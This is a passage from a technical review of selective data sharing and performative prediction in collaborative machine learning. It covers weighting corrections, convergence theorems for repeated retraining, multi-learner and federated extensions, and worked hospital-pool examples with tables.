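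The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk as long as every remaining record has some chance of selection. Otherwise the estimate leaves out the ignored records' contribution. In the hospital example, type 1 contributes 0.15 of the global risk of 0.20, so a learner that never selected type 1 would estimate 0.05 on average. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and following the preferred rule otherwise. If a hospital with two partitions did this with $\epsilon = 0.1$, each partition would have at least a 5 per cent chance of selection and no weight would exceed 20.

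### One weight per participant

Vijayan and Low correct for selective sharing with one weight per participant, which the organiser learns from the model's error on that participant's shared data. The weight scales all of a participant's records equally, so it can't change the mix of records that participant shared.

Suppose three participants share data that is 10, 20 and 30 per cent type 1, while the global distribution is 50 per cent type 1. If their weights $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ add up to one, the weighted pool has a type-1 fraction of

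$$a = 0.1\,h_1 + 0.2\,h_2 + 0.3\,h_3.$$

This can be at most 0.3, and only if two of the participants are ignored entirely. No set of participant weights can balance the data, but weighting individual records can. For example, counting each of the first participant's type-1 records nine times would balance that participant's data.

The learned weights move the pool slightly in the wrong direction. With losses of 0.30 on type 1 and 0.10 on type 0, the three validation errors are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the weighted pool is 19.7 per cent type 1, compared with 20 per cent under equal weights.

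This matters for what Vijayan and Low call Assumption 3.6. It has two parts. For any model $\theta$, there must be exactly one set of scores $\omega^*(\theta)$ at which the expected gradient of the score function $M$ is zero. The resulting weights must also make the expected training gradient equal the gradient of the global risk:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\omega^*(\theta),D)\big].$$

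Here $L$ is the weighted training loss and $D$ is the data the participants share. The first part is safe, because $M$ has a single minimum. The second part is much stronger. Let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the average losses on the two types, and suppose type-1 records are alike whoever shares them, and likewise for type 0. Then the difference between the two sides is

$$\left(\tfrac12 - a\right)\left(\nabla R_1 - \nabla R_0\right).$$

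When $a$ is at most 0.3, at least a fifth of the gap between the two gradients remains, regardless of the weights. So the assumption fails in this example unless the two types have the same gradient.

It does hold when every participant's shared data already matches the global distribution, since any weights then give the right gradient. It can also hold when the global distribution is a mixture of the shared ones, but only if the validation errors happen to produce the right mixture. Suppose the global distribution is 50 per cent type 1, and two participants share data that is 30 and 70 per cent type 1. Equal weights would give the right mixture, but the learned weights depend on validation errors and are not set to match the 50 per cent target. With the same losses as before, they give 48 per cent type 1 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 42 per cent at $\lambda = 0.1$.

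If a sufficiently flexible model fit both types perfectly, both gradients would be zero and the mix would no longer matter. But this could happen only at the end of training, and Assumption 3.6 covers every model throughout training.

Vijayan and Low defend the assumption by noting that theoretical work on bilevel optimisation often makes similar assumptions. Without it, the organiser's algorithm may still settle, but their convergence theorem no longer shows that it settles near a stationary point of the global risk. Even with the assumption, their error bound includes a term that depends on how few validation records the participants send, and running more rounds doesn't remove it.

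### When a skewed pool does little harm

A mismatch in the data doesn't always produce a wrong model. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and shares 40 per cent of the younger patients' records but 10 per cent of the older patients'. In the hospital as a whole, 80 per cent of the younger patients recover and 40 per cent of the older ones do. With enough shared records, a model that can make a separate prediction for each age group will learn both recovery rates correctly, whatever the mix of ages. A model that has to make the same prediction for everyone will predict a recovery rate of 72 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent.

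*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that when a model is too simple to express the true relationship between inputs and outputs, the best weight for each example in a large sample is the ratio of its input's density in the population to that input's density in the sample. Inverse-probability weights are proportional to this ratio when selection depends only on the inputs. A model that can express the true relationship doesn't need these weights in large samples.

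Selection on the outcome, by contrast, changes the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk of disease. If the hospital shares 10 per cent of patients with the disease and 40 per cent of those without, the odds of disease in the pool are a quarter of the true odds for every kind of patient. A patient whose true risk is 50 per cent will appear to have a 20 per cent risk. A more flexible model won't correct this error, because it will only estimate the 20 per cent figure more accurately.

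Farquhar and colleagues found a similar difference between simple and flexible models. For linear regression, their weights gave nearly the best possible test loss from few labelled records. For Bayesian neural networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, the weights removed the bias in the risk estimate but did not improve the trained models, and sometimes made them slightly worse. They explain that, without the weights, two errors partly cancel. Active learning picks hard records, which makes the loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. A hospital that shares mostly easy cases would lose this benefit, since both errors would make the loss look too low. They recommend using the weights to test a finished model, where overfitting to the training data is no longer an issue.

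In some settings, selective sharing is better than sharing everything. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents to play games. Each agent learns a function $Q(S,A)$ that predicts the future reward of taking action $A$ in state $S$, and it trains on a stored buffer of past experiences. It measures how surprising an experience was by the temporal-difference error,

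$$\big|R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the reward it received, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In the main version, an agent sends an experience to all the others if its error is in roughly the top tenth of the agent's last 1,500.

| Game | Training steps | Reward without sharing | Reward with selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
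| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial-Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

In Pursuit, where agents must cooperate to tag a target, agents that shared everything ended up doing slightly worse than agents that shared nothing. Sharing a small random fraction gave no significant improvement either. The best results came from sharing between 1 and 10 per cent of experiences, chosen for how surprising they were.

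The skew probably does less damage here because the shared experiences add to each agent's own data without replacing it. If nine partners each share a tenth of their experiences with an agent, its buffer still holds more of its own experiences than theirs, so common situations don't disappear. The agents also aren't trying to estimate an average over a fixed population.

A risk remains because the error depends on the reward. In a game of chance with a rare large prize, agents would tend to share their wins but not their losses, so the others could overrate the gamble. The method also assumes that all agents have the same actions and observations, and that the environment responds to each of them in the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect it to work for entirely asymmetric agents, because an experience that surprises the sender may not help the receiver learn.

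## When does repeated retraining settle?

The shared pool changes in response to each model, so an organiser's models may or may not settle as it keeps retraining on the pool. Vijayan and Low analyse the participants' algorithm and the organiser's separately, which leaves open whether the two settle when run together. The closest general answer comes from performative prediction, the theory Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

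### Stable points

The theory starts from a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution of data that follows its release. In a sharing loop, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the pool that arrives after the participants have seen $\theta$. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on its own data,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

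which for a sharing loop is the pool risk. Repeated retraining takes the data that followed the last model and finds the best fit to it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\varphi)\big].$$

A stable point $\theta_{PS}$ is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, so $G(\theta_{PS}) = \theta_{PS}$. The performative optimum $\theta_{PO}$ is the model with the lowest performative risk. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, but finding the optimum requires predicting how the data would change under every model the organiser might release.

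Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a stable point is much easier to verify than an optimum. To verify a stable point, the organiser releases the model, retrains it on the data participants share in response, and checks whether the parameters changed. To verify an optimum, the organiser would have to know what data participants would share in response to every other model.

Here, "stable" means only that retraining returns the same model. A loop that starts slightly away from a stable point may still move further away. The basic theory assumes a single learner and no memory, so a given model produces the same data whatever models came before it.

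### The convergence theorem

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data moves when the model changes:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a tenth of the records change from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.1.

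The strong convexity $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. When $\gamma$ is large, slight changes in the data don't move the minimum much. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues also apply this limit to changes in the model, although their proof for full retraining doesn't need this second condition.

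They show that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model:

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\| \le \rho^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

This rate is linear, so every round cuts the remaining distance by at least the same factor. At $\rho = 0.5$, ten rounds leave about a thousandth of the original distance. At $\rho = 0.95$, they may leave 60 per cent of it.

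The proof compares what happens after two different models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $f_\theta(\varphi)$ be the expected loss of a model $\varphi$ on the data that follows $\theta$, so that $G(\theta)$ minimises $f_\theta$ and $G(\theta')$ minimises $f_{\theta'}$. When both minimisers lie inside the allowed range of parameters, the argument fits on one line:

$$\gamma\,\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \|\nabla f_\theta(G(\theta'))\| = \|\nabla f_\theta(G(\theta'))-\nabla f_{\theta'}(G(\theta'))\| \le \varepsilon\beta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

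The left inequality holds because $f_\theta$ curves upwards by at least $\gamma$, so its gradient grows at least that fast with distance from its minimum. The equality holds because the gradient of $f_{\theta'}$ is zero at its own minimum. On the right, the two gradients differ only because the data differs. The data moves by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most $\beta$.

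Dividing by $\gamma$ shows that retraining brings any two models closer together by a factor of at least $\rho$. This makes retraining a contraction, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to a single fixed point.

### What happens without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one condition can stop retraining from converging. Without strong convexity, even a tiny reaction of the data to the model can do this. In their example, the loss is $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the data responds with $y = \varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If $\theta$ starts positive, $y$ is positive and retraining moves $\theta$ to $-1$. That makes $y$ negative, so the next round moves $\theta$ to $1$, and retraining keeps alternating between the two ends for any $\varepsilon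 > 0$.

Smoothness matters for a similar reason. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - \mathrm{sign}(z))^2$ and the data responds with $z = -\varepsilon\theta$. The loss is strongly convex in $\theta$, and the data moves only slightly when $\varepsilon$ is small, but each move crosses zero and flips the sign. The models again alternate between 1 and $-1$. This could happen in practice if an organiser used a cut-off to turn a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no label and the participants' reactions moved records across it.

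The loop can also cycle when the loss is well behaved but the data reacts too strongly. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1. If the data responds with $z = 1-\theta$, then $\varepsilon = 1$, and retraining moves the model from 0.6 to 0.4, then back to 0.6.

A reaction with a sudden jump has no finite sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is 0 if $\theta \ge \tfrac12$ and 1 otherwise. A hospital would behave this way if it sent only healthy patients' records when it thought the model overestimated a disease, and only sick patients' records when it thought the model underestimated it. No stable point exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

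Jumps like this are common where people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point.

### A sharing loop with one number

The theorem is easiest to apply when the model is a single number. As before, type 1 patients have the disease and make up half of the global distribution. The organiser wants to estimate that share, so the right answer is 0.5. The organiser uses half squared loss, for which the best fit is the share of type 1 patients in the pool.

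Suppose the hospitals react to the model so that type 1 makes up

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-0.5)}}$$

of the next pool. This logistic function always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 0.5 when the model is correct. The constant $k$ sets the direction and strength of the reaction. If $k$ is positive, the hospitals reinforce the model: when it overestimates type 1, they send more type 1. They might do this because they regard the type the model emphasises as the one the organiser wants. If $k$ is negative, they try to correct it by sending more of whichever type it underestimates.

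Retraining then amounts to $\theta_{t+1} = s(\theta_t)$. Because every record is either 0 or 1, the Wasserstein distance between two pools is the difference in their shares of type 1. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, with a slope of $k/4$, so the sensitivity is $|k|/4$. Since $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the theorem guarantees convergence when $|k| < 4$.

The table shows what happens when the first model is slightly too high, at 0.55.

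| $k$ | Next five models | Where the loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.48, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.98 |
| −8 | 0.40, 0.69, 0.18, 0.93, 0.03 | A cycle between 0.98 and 0.02 |

Whichever way the hospitals lean, the loop corrects its own error if their reactions are mild and fails to if they are strong. At $k = 8$, the hospitals reinforce a small error until the pool is almost entirely type 1. The loop has three fixed points, at about 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98, but models near 0.50 move away from it. If the first model had been 0.45, the loop would have ended at 0.02.

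At $k = -8$, the hospitals are trying to help, but they correct too strongly for retraining to settle. When the model is 0.05 too high, they respond with a pool in which type 1 is 0.10 too low. The next model has the same error as the pool, and the hospitals overcorrect again. The balanced model is the only one that retraining leaves unchanged, but retraining won't reach it unless it starts there.

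Convergence can be very slow close to the threshold. Suppose the first model is 0.9 and the organiser wants to get within 0.01 of the right answer. The theorem guarantees this within 8 rounds at $k = 2$ and within 74 rounds at $k = 3.8$, which is about six years of monthly retraining. At $k = 4$, the theorem no longer applies, but this loop still converges because the logistic curve flattens away from the centre. Starting from 0.55, it takes about 3,600 rounds to get within 0.01.

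Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the rate $\rho^t$ is the best possible guarantee under these assumptions, because some problems converge no faster.

Real pools also contain sampling noise. With 100 records a round, the share of type 1 typically differs from its expected value by 0.05. If the hospitals hardly react, the model's error stays at about that size. At $k = 3.6$, however, the loop carries so much of each error into the next round that the typical error grows to about 0.11. At $k = 8$, noise alone is enough to push a perfectly balanced first model towards one extreme or the other.

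### The optimum for the pool

Stable points and performative optima can differ even when retraining converges. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ when a data point moves by one unit, Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

Switching from the stable point to a model at distance $d$ raises the loss on the data that the stable point produces by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. The resulting change in the data can reduce the loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. Switching can therefore lower the overall loss only if $d$ is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$.

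In the hospital example, $L_z = 1$, so the bound is $|k|/2$. This is 0.2 at $k = 0.4$ and 1.5 at $k = 3$. The second value is uninformative because the model can only lie between 0 and 1. The gap can be large when $k = 3$. Retraining settles at 0.5, with a pool risk of 0.125. If the organiser instead released a model that put the share of type 1 at 1, the hospitals would send 82 per cent type 1, and the model's pool risk would be 0.091.

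That model would be the performative optimum, but it would be much worse for the actual patients, with a global risk of 0.25, twice that of the balanced model. In many applications of performative prediction, the data collected after a model is deployed describes the people it serves, so the optimum is a sensible goal. In a sharing loop, however, the pool contains only what participants chose to send, so a low pool risk may just mean that the model has made the pool easier to predict.

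### Smaller steps and older data

An organiser doesn't have to refit the model completely each round. In repeated gradient descent, it takes one step of size $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the loss on the current pool, then releases the result. With half squared loss, this gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\,s(\theta_t),$$

so the model moves only part of the way to the pool's share.

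This works well against overcorrection. At $k = -8$ and $\eta = 0.25$, a first model of 0.55 leads to 0.513, 0.503 and 0.501, whereas full retraining fell into a cycle. Any step smaller than two-thirds makes the loop converge if it starts close enough to 0.5. But small steps don't help when hospitals reinforce the model. At $k = 8$, the same step size gives 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60, and the loop still ends at 0.98 but takes longer to get there.

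The theorem for single gradient steps doesn't capture this difference, because sensitivity measures only the size of the reaction, not its direction. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence when $\varepsilon < \gamma/[(\beta+\gamma)(1+1.5\eta\beta)]$. In the hospital example with $\eta = 0.25$, this requires $|k| < 1.45$, which is stricter than the condition for full retraining. They left open whether gradient steps really need weaker reactions or whether their analysis was too cautious. Later work, which Farina and Perdomo summarise, suggests the analysis was too cautious, because gradient descent on individual samples converges whenever $\rho < 1$ if the steps shrink over time.

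Training on all the pools so far, rather than only the newest, has a similar effect to taking smaller steps. If the organiser does this at $k = -8$, the successive models are 0.40, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.50. At $k = 8$, they are 0.60, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.71, and they keep rising. Old data dampens swings because successive errors have opposite signs and cancel. When the hospitals reinforce the model, the errors all have the same sign, so averaging them only slows the drift.

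Khorsandi and colleagues proved that training on the average of the last two pools converges for some problems where training on only the newest can fail. They measure sensitivity to predictions, and in that setting the threshold rises from 1 to about 1.155. In a credit-scoring simulation, using two pools nearly halved the change in loss caused by each release in the early rounds, and longer windows gave smaller additional gains. Under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, however, no way of weighting past pools can guarantee a rate faster than $(\rho/2)^t$.

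Averaging the models can reduce sampling noise. When $\rho < 1$, *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) recommends letting the loop run for a while and then averaging only the later models, since the early ones still depend heavily on the starting point. The waiting and averaging periods both grow in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)$.

### When reactions exceed the threshold

When plain retraining fails at $\rho > 1$, another algorithm can often find a stable point if there is only one parameter. At $k = -8$, for example, the organiser could release a model each round, check whether the pool's share of type 1 is higher or lower than the estimate, and halve the range in which the stable point could lie. Ten rounds would locate it to within 0.001.

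With many parameters, no such shortcut is likely to exist. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding an approximately stable point becomes PPAD-complete once $\rho$ is slightly above 1. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for them. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data responds linearly to the model. It concerns the worst case, so particular sharing loops may be far easier.

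Adding a penalty to the loss can make retraining converge by increasing $\gamma$ until $\rho$ falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points. In the hospital example, suppose the organiser adds the common penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, which pulls parameters towards zero. At $k = 8$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, $\gamma$ rises to 2.5 and $\rho$ falls from 2 to 0.8, so retraining must converge. However, it converges to a model that estimates the share of type 1 at less than 1 per cent, even if the first model was exactly right.

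Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by changing what counts as a solution. The organiser keeps a collection of models and picks one at random for each release. The collection is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data these releases produce. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, even when the data responds to its choices. Farina and Perdomo prove that the models from any such algorithm form a stable collection, with no condition on how the data reacts.

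Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex. In the example where the data jumps between 0 and 1, its models approach $\tfrac12$, although no single stable model exists. With half squared loss and outcomes between 0 and 1, the collection of models from 100 rounds is within 0.028 of stability on average. Retraining only on the newest pool does not have this property. In the cycle at $k = -8$, each model has an expected loss of about 0.47 on the pool that follows it, whereas a fixed model of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.125 on the same pools.

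This is a strong result about stability, but stability doesn't make the pool representative. At $k = 8$, retraining on all past data still drifts towards 0.98, and the resulting collection of models is stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition.

### Neural networks

Most modern models are neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters, so the original theorem doesn't apply. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by analyzing the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't convex in the network's weights. People also usually react to what a model predicts, and two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

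For a sufficiently rich class of models, they show that retraining converges if

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss in the prediction, $M$ is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and $C$ limits how rare the reaction can make any kind of input. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ now uses the chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each kind of record is under two models. If it uses Wasserstein distance instead, in some cases retraining alternates between two models however small the sensitivity is. For real networks, which can only approximate the best predictions, a stricter condition guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of a stable model. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the approximation error.

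One test case for repeated retraining resembles a sharing policy. The procedure draws a record, rejects it with probability $f(x)+\delta$, and replaces a rejected record with a fresh random draw. Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction, which lies between 0 and $1-\delta$. The prediction matters less when $\delta$ is larger, and the theory guarantees convergence for networks when $\delta$ is above about 0.67. In simulations with credit data and a small two-layer network, retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as expected.

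The replacements make this loop much milder than most sharing loops. Every kind of record keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of its original frequency, so at $\delta = 0.7$ no kind's frequency can fall by more than 30 per cent. In the hospital example at $k = 8$, by contrast, type 0 falls from 50 per cent of the pool to about 2 per cent. If participants stop sharing one type entirely in response to one model but not another, the chi-squared divergence can be infinite, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

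The theory also assumes that the organiser finds the best network every round, which is rarely feasible. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, instead study ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using a small random sample at a time. They look for a model whose expected gradient on its own data is close to zero. This is a weaker goal than a stable point, because a network can have a zero gradient without being the best fit.

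Li and Wai's result holds for any sensitivity $\varepsilon$, but the gradient may never reach zero. If the organiser releases the model after every step, the bound on the squared gradient keeps a term that grows with $\varepsilon$, however long training lasts. If the organiser takes many steps between releases, the remaining term is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than the first term when reactions are weak. In their experiment with a spam filter, waiting between releases gave a larger advantage when the senders reacted more strongly.

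A guarantee of this kind can be uninformative when reactions are strong. In the hospital example with exact gradients, the leftover term is $4\varepsilon^2$. At $k = 0.4$ this is 0.04, so the model should end up within about 0.2 of the pool's share. At $k = 8$ it is 16, which excludes nothing because the squared gradient in this example never exceeds 1.

### When only part of the pool reacts

Some of the data in a real collaboration won't respond to the model, for instance because a contract requires certain hospitals to send a random sample. Lee and Zrnic show what this does to convergence. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is unresponsive, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most

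$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}.$$

The unresponsive data dilutes the reaction, so retraining can settle even if everyone else responds more sensitively. In the hospital example, the condition becomes $|k| < 4/(1-\alpha)$. If 60 per cent of the pool comes from random samples, the factor at $k = \pm 8$ is 0.8, and retraining converges to 0.5 instead of running away or cycling.

Where the loop settles then depends on the unresponsive data, though not always in proportion. Suppose $k = 8$ and only 30 per cent of the contracted hospitals' patients are type 1. The model settles at about 0.22, rather than at 0.3 or between 0.3 and 0.5, because the other hospitals see a low estimate and send even less data from type 1 patients.

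Such data may also change over time, in which case the stable point moves and retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic measure how well it does by adding up, over all rounds, the difference between the deployed model's loss and the loss of that round's stable point. Their bound on this total is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho_\alpha}\Big(\|\theta_1-\theta_1^{PS}\| + \sum_t \|\theta_{t+1}^{PS}-\theta_t^{PS}\|\Big),$$

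where $\rho_\alpha$ is the contraction factor for the smallest unresponsive fraction in any round. So retraining copes well with slow changes and poorly with fast, erratic ones.

Feedback can also make those changes larger. With the 60 per cent mixture and $k = 8$, if the share of type 1 in the contracted hospitals' data rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the stable point moves from 0.50 to 0.53. If the other hospitals didn't react and the rest of the pool stayed balanced, the same change would move the model by only 0.006, so their reactions make the effect about five times as large.

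## What changes when many participants learn at once?

The single-learner theorem assumes one model and a population that reacts to it. In a collaboration, the organiser adjusts the model while every hospital adjusts its sharing policy, so each learns under conditions that the others keep changing. Researchers have extended performative prediction to many learners in several ways, which differ mainly in whose model affects each learner's data.

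### Whose model does the data react to?

In the simplest case, each participant's data reacts only to that participant's own model. Li, Yau and Wai (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, give the example of regional email servers that train a spam filter together. Users adapt to the filter on their own server, and the servers exchange parameters with their neighbours until they agree on one filter. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the sensitivity of server $i$'s data, and let $\gamma$ and $\beta$ again be the strong convexity and smoothness of the loss. Retraining converges to a single stable filter if

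$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Only the average sensitivity matters because the servers minimise their average loss. When the filter changes, the gradient of that loss changes by the average of the changes at the individual servers, and the rest of the single-learner proof is unchanged. Suppose $\gamma/\beta = 1$ and three servers have sensitivities of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The third server might never settle if it retrained alone, but the group settles because the average is 0.6, which is below 1. Li and colleagues also show that some loops diverge once the average reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

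The servers can approach the stable filter without retraining fully. In each round of the paper's algorithm, every server releases its current filter, draws a record from users who have reacted to it, averages its parameters with its neighbours' and takes one gradient step. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the expected squared distance from the stable filter falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and the squared disagreement between servers falls faster, as $1/t^2$. A poorly connected network slows convergence only in the early rounds.

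Like the single-learner condition, this one does not account for the direction of the reactions. In the one-number example, suppose half the hospitals reinforce the model with $k = 8$ and the other half overcorrect with $k = -8$. The average sensitivity is 2, twice the limit. But whenever one half sends more type 1, the other half sends less by the same amount, so the pool stays balanced and retraining reaches 0.5 in one round.

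Narang and colleagues studied a case where each participant trains a separate model for its own purposes, and its data reacts to everyone's models. Rival lenders are a natural example, since applicants whom one lender rejects will apply to another. As Li and colleagues report the result, a stable set of models exists if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i^2 < \left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

With 25 equally sensitive lenders and $\gamma/\beta = 1$, each sensitivity must be below 0.2, whereas the averaging condition allows any value below 1. The sum of squares comes from treating all the models as one long list of parameters. If that list moves by one unit, participant $i$'s best model moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon_i/\gamma$, and the combined movement is the square root of the sum of the squared individual movements. Part of the difference between the two conditions comes from how they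 measure change. When all 25 lenders change their models by one unit, the list moves by five units, so with a sensitivity of 0.2 each lender's best model can still move by up to one unit in response.

### From stability to chaos

All the models can also shape one common distribution. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, have in mind hedge funds that predict the same prices and move them by trading on their predictions. Each fund predicts an outcome from several features, and the outcome responds to the sum of the funds' models:

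$$y = \Big(\theta_0 - \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is fund $i$'s influence, for example its capital, and $\Lambda = \sum_i\lambda_i$ is the funds' collective influence. The minus sign means that the data moves against the models.

Each model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to one. The funds update them by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient and then rescales the weights. With two features, a model is a single number $p$, the weight on the first feature. If all the funds start from the same model and use the same learning rate $\eta$, their shared $p$ follows

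$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - u\,(p_t - v),$$

where $v$ is the stable point and $u$ is proportional to $\eta(1+\Lambda)$. In the paper's simulation, $v = 0.7$ and $u = 20\eta(1+\Lambda)$. The stable point attracts nearby models only if $u < 2/[v(1-v)]$, which is about 9.5 here. The table shows what the equation gives at $\eta = 0.05$ from a first model of 0.2.

| Collective influence | $u$ | Next five models | Where the loop ends |
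|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.97, 0.71, 0.69, 0.71, 0.69 | A cycle between 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | 15 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 | Chaos |

If each fund has an influence of 1, the system settles with eight funds but not with nine, even though no fund has become less cautious. All the funds correct the same error at the same time, so the data responds to their combined correction and overshoots. Reducing the learning rate restores stability, but the largest safe rate, about $0.48/(1+\Lambda)$, falls as more funds join.

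Piliouras and Yu prove that both outcomes occur in more general settings. For given influences, and under some technical conditions, small enough learning rates always lead to the stable point, which in their model is also the performative optimum. But with two features that aren't too strongly correlated and any fixed common learning rate, the loop becomes chaotic once the collective influence is large enough. They use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. In the simulation, the chaos persisted when the learner estimated gradients from small samples.

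A shared pool resembles this case because all the hospitals' choices feed into one distribution, but the pool averages those choices, whereas the funds' influences add up. If every hospital reacts with $k = -8$, the pool also has $k = -8$, whether there are three hospitals or three hundred. As long as each hospital's fraction of the pool stays fixed, the limit therefore applies to the average sensitivity, as it does for the email servers, with larger contributors counting for more.

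The reactions can still add up if each hospital tries to fix the whole problem. Suppose the organiser announces that the pool is 60 type-1 records short, and ten hospitals each send 60 more. The pool ends up with 540 too many. Sending 60 would have been right if only one hospital had done it. When they all do, they overshoot as the hedge funds did, and the overshoot grows with the number of hospitals.

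### Federated versions

Jin and colleagues' *Performative Federated Learning* (2024) adapts federated averaging to data that reacts to the model. According to the summary in Qian, Liu and colleagues' *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), the method approaches a stable point at a rate of $1/r$ after $r$ rounds if the average sensitivity is small enough. The upper bound on the distance between the stable point and the performative optimum is proportional to that average.

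*PROFL* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) aims for the optimum instead. Jin and colleagues' clients follow only the ordinary gradient, which treats the current data as fixed. PROFL adds a second part to the gradient that estimates how the data would change with the model. To make this estimate, each client compares the distribution of its data under several recent models. If a client has too few records to do this reliably, the server groups it with similar clients and averages their estimates.

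Zheng and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum for some non-convex problems. These must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is zero only where the risk is at its minimum. The neighbourhood's size depends partly on how much corrupted data remains.

They analyse a special case that is very close to a sharing loop. The data comes from several groups whose own distributions never change, and the model affects only each group's share of the data. Type A and type B would be two such groups. But the performative optimum can be the wrong target in a sharing loop, as it was in the one-number example at $k = 3$.

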